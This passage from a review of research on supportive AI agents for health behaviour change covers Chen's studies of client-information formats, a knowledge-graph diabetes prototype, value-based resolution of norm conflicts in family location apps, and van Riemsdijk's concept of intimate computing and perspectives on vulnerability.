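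If the information reaches a professional, it has to be in a form they can use. The second study, with 94 participants from Prolific, compared three forms. One group read the original dialogue between agent and client. Another read a list of the client's reasons, sorted under headings such as "Mental state" and "Work-Related Constraints". The third used the "360° tool", a circular diagram with an icon for each kind of reason. Clicking an icon opens the client's statement. Each participant went through eight cases in which someone had not kept to a goal. Some cases were short (about 125 words as a dialogue) and others long (about 250).

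After each case, participants chose the client's main reasons from several options and then predicted what the client would do in a similar situation. At the end, they imagined that they had to advise the client and rated the format. These are the results, with short and long cases combined:

| Format | Correct about reasons | Time for a correct answer about reasons | Usefulness (1–7) | Ease of use (1–7) |
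|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 97% | 59 seconds | 5.63 | 5.77 |
| List | 93% | 40 seconds | 5.98 | 5.88 |
| 360° tool | 91% | 53 seconds | 6.15 | 6.19 |

Readers of the original dialogue were significantly more accurate than the other two groups. The list took about a third less time to read than the dialogue, while the tool was not significantly faster, probably because people had to click on the icons one by one. The 19 seconds saved by the list matter little for a single conversation, but a GP with a 15-minute appointment and three months of conversations to catch up on might accept a few percentage points less accuracy to save that time.

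The tool got the best ratings, although its users understood the cases no better than readers of the list and slightly worse than readers of the dialogue. A designer who relied on ratings alone would therefore choose a format that did not improve understanding of the client. When participants could choose between their own format and the original dialogue, 61% of the tool's users preferred the tool, but only 38% of the list's readers preferred the list. Those who wanted the dialogue said it gave them the full context.

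No format was good for predicting what the client would do next. Participants in all three groups were right a little over half the time, and guessing would be right a third of the time if every question had three options, like the sample question. Chen reports that longer cases made predictions more accurate, with readers of the dialogue getting 62% right for long cases and 46% for short ones. This finding is doubtful because the table of response times lists more correct answers for the short cases, 75 against 57. The same reversal appears in all three formats, which suggests that somebody swapped the labels in one of the tables. It is therefore unclear whether the extra detail made predictions more or less accurate.

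The participants were mostly lay people, but real coaches might not do better. Participants who rated their own knowledge of healthy living highly were less accurate about the client's reasons. Chen suggests that they were overconfident and read less carefully.

The researchers also wrote all eight dialogues and assumed that the information in them was correct. In practice, a person or program has to turn a messy conversation into a list, and each wrongly sorted statement would mislead the coach. The study did not test a summary written by a large language model, which by 2026 was the obvious alternative to all three formats. Chen names this as a topic for later research.

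### From one answer to a recommendation

Turning conversation into structured information is one of the jobs of the prototype that Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2024) describe in *Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*. It is for people with type 2 diabetes and stores what it has learned in knowledge graphs, which are networks of short statements that each link two things. The published example is a user called Pedro who says "I love walking". From there, an answer would go through the system like this:

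1. The dialogue component, which follows fixed rules, asks Pedro about his habits and reasons and receives the sentence.
2. The extraction component turns it into a statement with a subject, a relation and an object: Pedro – like – walking. It can attach the context in which Pedro said it.
3. The system adds the statement to Pedro's user graph. This is the prototype's semantic user model, and it also contains his blood sugar, weight, values and social support, and his doctor's advice.
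4. The reasoning engine compares his health data with a second graph of medical knowledge about diabetes and its treatment. Suppose it concludes that he needs more physical activity.
5. It then goes back to the user graph to find an activity that suits him, and recommends a walk with his family instead of a session at the gym.

If the information is incomplete or contradictory, the engine can also ask another question or withhold its recommendation. As with the earlier user models, Pedro or his doctor could check every statement behind the advice.

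Even in this simple example, the second step weakens "love" to "like". If Pedro loves walking and merely likes the gym, the engine needs that difference to choose between them. The 2018 framework for calculating advice could have expressed the difference as a number, but the published example does not.

The prototype's conversations follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. The developers chose rules because alignment dialogues are complex and rules make them easier to manage. The rules also make the prototype predictable, but the diabetes experts had warned against scripted dialogue. The developers mention language models only in their plans, as simulated users for testing the system. Chen later suggests using language models to make the conversations richer.

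Nobody has evaluated the whole system with users. Visitors to the 2024 HHAI conference could talk to it and watch the graphs change, and Chen and colleagues report that the visitors liked it. This demonstration shows that the components work together, but not that the extraction is reliable, that the recommendations are medically sound or that anyone would follow them. The thesis's abstract nevertheless calls the recommended actions "clinically sound".

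Van Riemsdijk's connection to the prototype is indirect. The dialogue component builds on the alignment dialogues that she, Chen and others had proposed. The opening sentence of the prototype's description cites her 2015 paper on socially adaptive electronic partners for the claim that support has to adapt to users in unforeseen circumstances.

### What the studies left out

None of the studies followed people who were trying to change a habit with an agent's help, so none can show that alignment dialogues lead to better support or healthier behaviour. Chen acknowledges that this is an assumption. It is a reasonable one, since an agent that knows why someone skipped a run should give better advice than one that does not. But the better advice might make no difference, or people might stop answering after a few conversations. Most participants were also young and comfortable online, and the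 lapses they discussed had no consequences for them.

Another limitation is that the researchers treated concrete tasks as goals. Someone who plans to go to the gym may want to lose weight or may want company. If the agent does not ask which, it could respond to a missed session by suggesting a solitary run, which helps with weight loss but provides no company. Chen argues that the agent may learn the purpose by asking about the lapse. The agent would also need to know when it has asked enough, a problem the thesis does not solve.

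### When support becomes harmful

The thesis ends with an ethical reflection on users who want something harmful, a problem that the 2023 papers left open. Chen's examples are a user who wants to exercise to a dangerous degree, manipulate others or skip medication against medical advice. The agent could refuse, gently steer the user towards something else or call in a human expert. To do any of these, it has to recognise where the limits are, and Chen wants those limits to reflect professional ethics and society's interests as well as the user's wishes.

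Calling in an expert raises the privacy problem from the diabetes study again, even though it sounds like the safest choice. Users who find out that the agent reports skipped medication may stop telling it when they skip a dose, and then neither the agent nor the doctor knows.

But Chen also argues that health is not a neutral goal, because judgements about what is healthy depend partly on culture, and people often treat being overweight as a moral failing. A user may reject a weight-loss goal for good reasons, for instance because pursuing it damages their mental health. In that case, the agent should stop trying to persuade them, and good support might even mean helping them defend their position to others.

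Both arguments are convincing, but in one case the agent should resist the user and in the other it should give way. The two cases can look the same to an observer, who sees only a person declining to do what a doctor recommends. The thesis gives no test for telling them apart. The obvious considerations are how much harm would follow, how soon and to whom, and a missed insulin dose is clearly different from a declined diet. Many cases are in between, such as a man with diabetes who decides that family dinners are worth somewhat higher blood sugar.

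The prototype already contains an answer to this, although its developers do not present it as an ethical choice. Medical knowledge and health data determine the type of intervention the user needs, and the user's values and preferences only affect which action the engine selects within that type. Pedro can have a walk instead of the gym. If he decided, for good reasons, not to exercise more at all, his values could not change the type of intervention, because it is determined first.

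## Intimate computing and its place in the programme

The prototype puts medical need first and personal values second, and users cannot change this order. Van Riemsdijk has argued against such fixed rules since 2015, and intimate computing grew out of that work.

### Agents that adapt to people's norms

Geofencing software alerts a parent or carer when a child or a person with dementia leaves an area they are supposed to stay in. In *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (2015), van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser used it to show what goes wrong when developers build such norms in as fixed rules. If one parent comes home early and takes the child shopping, the alert needlessly frightens the other parent. If the trip is to buy that parent a birthday present, the alert also spoils the surprise. Adding an exception for each case would not be enough, because new cases keep coming up in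 family life.

The alternative was an agent that belongs to one person but lets others in that person's life add or change its norms while it is in use, if they have the right to do so. The agent would also link each norm to the value it serves, so in the shopping case it could infer that the child has broken the norm but is safe with a trusted adult. Before accepting a new norm, it would check whether it could comply, and warn people if it could not guarantee compliance. According to TU Delft, the aim was to support people "without people having to adapt their way of living to the software".

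Van Riemsdijk and colleagues admit that letting people change the norms also creates more opportunities for abuse. They want firm ethical limits on use, but concede that such limits depend on context and are hard to define in advance. For example, they call it unethical for a school to use geofencing to find out whether a child is skipping classes, but plenty of parents would disagree.

### A conflict between two norms

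Norms that people add separately will sometimes clash. Alex Kayal wrote a doctoral thesis on location sharing in families, *Normative Social Applications* (2017), with van Riemsdijk as a copromotor. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues later tested whether software could resolve clashes between norms based on the user's values, in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (2018).

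In one of their scenarios, eight-year-old Mary is going to the park alone for the first time. Her father Paul wants her phone to share her location with him when she is there. He also has a meeting from three to five and wants no location messages during it. If Mary gets to the park at four, the app has to break one of the two agreements.

To choose, the app needs to know how Paul divides a total weight of 1 among five values, and how he would divide it for what each agreement promotes. For each value, it then checks which agreement is closer to Paul's general weighting. The article's appendix has a set of invented numbers for two unnamed agreements. Matched to Paul's two agreements as an illustration, they look like this:

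| Value | Paul in general | Share at the park | No sharing from 3 to 5 | Closer to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No sharing |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No sharing |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No sharing |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Share |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |

Three values favour leaving Paul alone and one favours telling him, so if all five count equally, he hears nothing until five o'clock. Oddly, sharing loses on safety, Paul's most important value, even though it does far more for safety than not sharing does. This is because the method rewards the option whose score is closer to the weight Paul gives a value, and sharing's 0.5 is further from his 0.3 than the 0.2 for not sharing. An option can therefore serve Paul's priorities better and still lose.

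For the study, 396 adults recruited online played either a parent or an eight-year-old. They created agreements, rated them and, in 1,067 conflicts, indicated which one they preferred. A statistical model based only on the participant and the order of the agreements predicted 68.4% of the choices, because people tended to prefer the newer agreement. Adding values raised this to 75.1%, adding instead whether an agreement required or forbade something raised it to 77.6%, and adding both raised it to 77.9%. Values therefore help predict what people want, but they add very little to what the software could already get from the wording of the agreements. The model also estimated for itself how much each value counted, so its success does not show that the closest agreement is the one people want.

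For the 2015 vision, a bigger limitation is that both agreements in each conflict came from the same person. Paul's agreements conflict only with each other, and Mary's wishes about being tracked are not considered. Kayal and colleagues chose this as a simple first step and expected authority to matter once different people's norms conflict. They also warned that users may not accept an app that settles conflicts for them, even if its predictions are accurate.

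A year later, in *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) went in the other direction and calculated norms from a user's values. People then don't have to state every rule, but the agent's record of their values becomes much more important.

### Computing with vulnerability

The term "intimate technology" was already in use. The Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on Dutch society, had published a report by van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues (2014), *Intimate technology: The battle for our body and behaviour*. In June 2018, van Riemsdijk gave a public lecture on designing such technologies well. Delft Design for Values' notice for the lecture, *Designing Good Intimate Technologies* (2018), lists smart homes, location apps and high-tech clothing as examples, and mentions their benefits for health and safety as well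 as worries about what they do to people.

Van Riemsdijk also wrote an undated essay for the Rathenau Institute, *Engineers, see that we can share the right data*, while still at Delft, with "Intimate Computing" already in her job title. Her main example is a digital pill that reports to the doctor when a patient has swallowed it. Patients can withdraw consent, but then they share nothing. She wants options between full sharing and none. Someone who forgets a pill now and then needs only a reminder, while someone who forgets constantly may need family or a doctor to know. A patient and her family could agree that the software will alert them if she has not taken her medication at six. The software would still have to determine whether to send the alert at 6.01 or wait half an hour.

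The essay draws on the theory of technological mediation, a philosophical account of how technology shapes what people do. Van Riemsdijk argues that our actions are never fully autonomous, because technology always influences us, but that we can be free by being conscious of how we use it. This is a realistic goal for a support agent, but awareness alone seems insufficient. A patient who knows that the pill sends information about her, but agrees only because she fears annoying her doctor, is not very free. Van Riemsdijk also writes that sharing is important for people who constantly forget and that users should decide what they share, but does not address the hardest case, in which a forgetful patient refuses to share.

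Van Riemsdijk's definition of intimate computing as "computing with vulnerability" also dates from 2018. The "with" reflects the aim of helping people live with their vulnerabilities and reflect on them, rather than engineering them away. Two further terms on her University of Twente profile describe what this requires. *Responsible agency* means that people keep their say in shaping their lives with technology. The agency is the person's, although in this field an "agent" is usually a program. *Interactive machine reasoning* is her name for techniques that let a person and a machine build up and interpret knowledge together. For example, the software might ask whether 6.01 counts as late, and the patient might answer that she eats later on Fridays. Alignment dialogues fit this description well, though the profile does not mention them.

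### Three perspectives on vulnerability

The meaning of "vulnerability" was still rather open. In *Three Perspectives on Human Vulnerability* (July 2025), van Grunsven, Jacobs and colleagues distinguished individualist, relationalist and enactivist perspectives, drawing on several philosophical traditions and on critical disability studies. Van Riemsdijk is the last of the nine authors.

Broadly, an individualist looks for vulnerability in the person, such as a weak heart or a poor memory. A relationalist looks at dependence on other people and at who has power over whom. Enactivism is the view that living beings make sense of the world by acting in it with their bodies, so an enactivist looks at how a person's body and surroundings work together. The lead author also combines enactivism with disability studies in *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments* (2025), whose title places part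 of the problem in the environment.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Ria has type 2 diabetes, and an agent is helping her take a walk every evening, but she has not gone out for a week.

From the individualist perspective, the trouble may be sore feet or forgetfulness. The agent could remind her, suggest a shorter walk and advise her to have her feet checked.

The relationalist would ask who else is involved. Ria looks after her grandchildren in the evenings because her daughter works late, so reminders to walk then only add to the pressure. The agent could propose morning walks, or help her talk to her daughter about the evenings. The agent is also part of these relationships, since reporting missed walks to her GP would give her one more person to answer to.

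The enactivist would ask what the walk is like for her. Since she fell last winter, kerbs and dark corners have felt threatening, and she walks stiffly, which makes another fall more likely. A well-lit route with benches might help more than encouragement. A step count might even do harm if it draws her attention away from how her legs feel.

Van Grunsven and colleagues argue that engineers should be able to adopt all three perspectives and consider what each brings to a design. Otherwise, technology meant to relieve a vulnerability may worsen it or create a new one. Designed from the individualist perspective alone, Ria's agent would nag her while she is busy with small children, and she might feel judged, as people in the focus groups did. Designed from the relationalist perspective alone, it might involve so many helpers that they end up supervising her. An agent that attended only to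 her experience of walking could find her a pleasant route but overlook a dangerous blood sugar reading.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which is about humanlike AI, uses an existing philosophical term for harm of this sort, *pathogenic vulnerability*, which means vulnerability that the response to a problem creates or makes worse. It is a particular risk for health apps. Naomi Jacobs, the second author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a 2019 abstract on PhilPeople that technology for changing behaviour is especially valuable for vulnerable people, and that nobody had looked explicitly at the ethical concerns it raises for them.

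Designers still have to decide what to do when the three perspectives conflict. Telling Ria's daughter about the missed walks might get Ria some help but might also embarrass her. Van Grunsven and colleagues leave open how best to bring the perspectives into design work with future users, and how to divide responsibility within a team so that each perspective is taken seriously.

Critics cited in *The Popularity, Plurality, and Vagueness of Vulnerability* raise a more basic objection, that talk of vulnerability leads to "a paternalistic blend of care and control", especially for marginalised groups. An agent that classed Ria as vulnerable could easily use that to justify overruling her. One reply is that everyone is vulnerable, so the word singles nobody out. That helps with the stigma, but *Situating Vulnerability* stresses that vulnerability is also unequal, and a designer who gives some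 users more protection than others is again sorting people. Van Riemsdijk's insistence that users have their own say is therefore necessary, because without it computing with vulnerability could easily become a way of managing people classed as vulnerable.

### How well it fits Hybrid Intelligence

The most direct connection between intimate computing and the programme is a link on the University of Twente's Hybrid Intelligence page, which gives a page on the intimate-computing site as Twente's own project website. Twente therefore presents its part in the programme under the heading of intimate computing. This does not show that the other universities adopted the idea, and the link may only reflect who the contact person is.

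Funding does not connect them either. Van Riemsdijk's Vidi grant supported her work on the 2015 paper, and a national programme called COMMIT supported the 2018 article. Both publications came out before Hybrid Intelligence began. Twente's publication record lists no funder for the paper by van Grunsven and colleagues, so there is no basis for crediting it to Hybrid Intelligence.

The ideas overlap more. In the 2020 agenda's short passage on intimate technologies, users state their norms and values while using a system, which is close to what van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed in 2015. The practical setting is also shared, since VU Amsterdam mentions lifestyle advice among the programme's applications.

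But the agenda centres on teams, shared goals and complementary skills, and does not develop vulnerability as a theme. Complementary skills do imply weaknesses, since nobody needs a partner for what they do well alone, but needing help with a task is different from being open to harm by the helper. A scientist who cannot read ten thousand papers loses little by letting a machine do it. Ria's agent, by contrast, holds information about her body, her family and her lapses, and the better it does its job, the more it holds. She and the agent may not even share a goal on an evening when she wants it to leave her alone.

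For responsible HI, the idea of vulnerability suggests one answer to the agenda's question of how to measure ethical performance. An agent could obey every rule in its specification and still leave Ria unable to keep up her walks without it, or less willing to be honest with her GP. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow users for months and then switch the agent off, which is slow but straightforward. The idea helps less with the thesis's problem of users who want something harmful, because calling someone vulnerable does not show whether they are making a mistake or a choice.

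The agenda's goal for explainable HI is explanations that suit the user's needs and capabilities. Considering the user's vulnerability shows that even a correct explanation can hurt, for instance if the agent tells Ria that she evidently values comfort more than health. It also means the agent should explain more. If freedom depends on being conscious of technology's influence, Ria needs to know why the agent recommends a walk, that it is trying to persuade her, and who will see her answer.

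Both of these additions are inferences. Van Riemsdijk's profile connects responsible agency with responsible AI in general but does not mention the programme's research lines, and the 2025 paper is written for engineers in responsible computing. The best-documented link between intimate computing and the programme is Chen's thesis, which the programme funded and van Riemsdijk co-supervised. One of its experiments measured shame and guilt, which is a way of checking whether an agent's attempt to help someone has hurt them.
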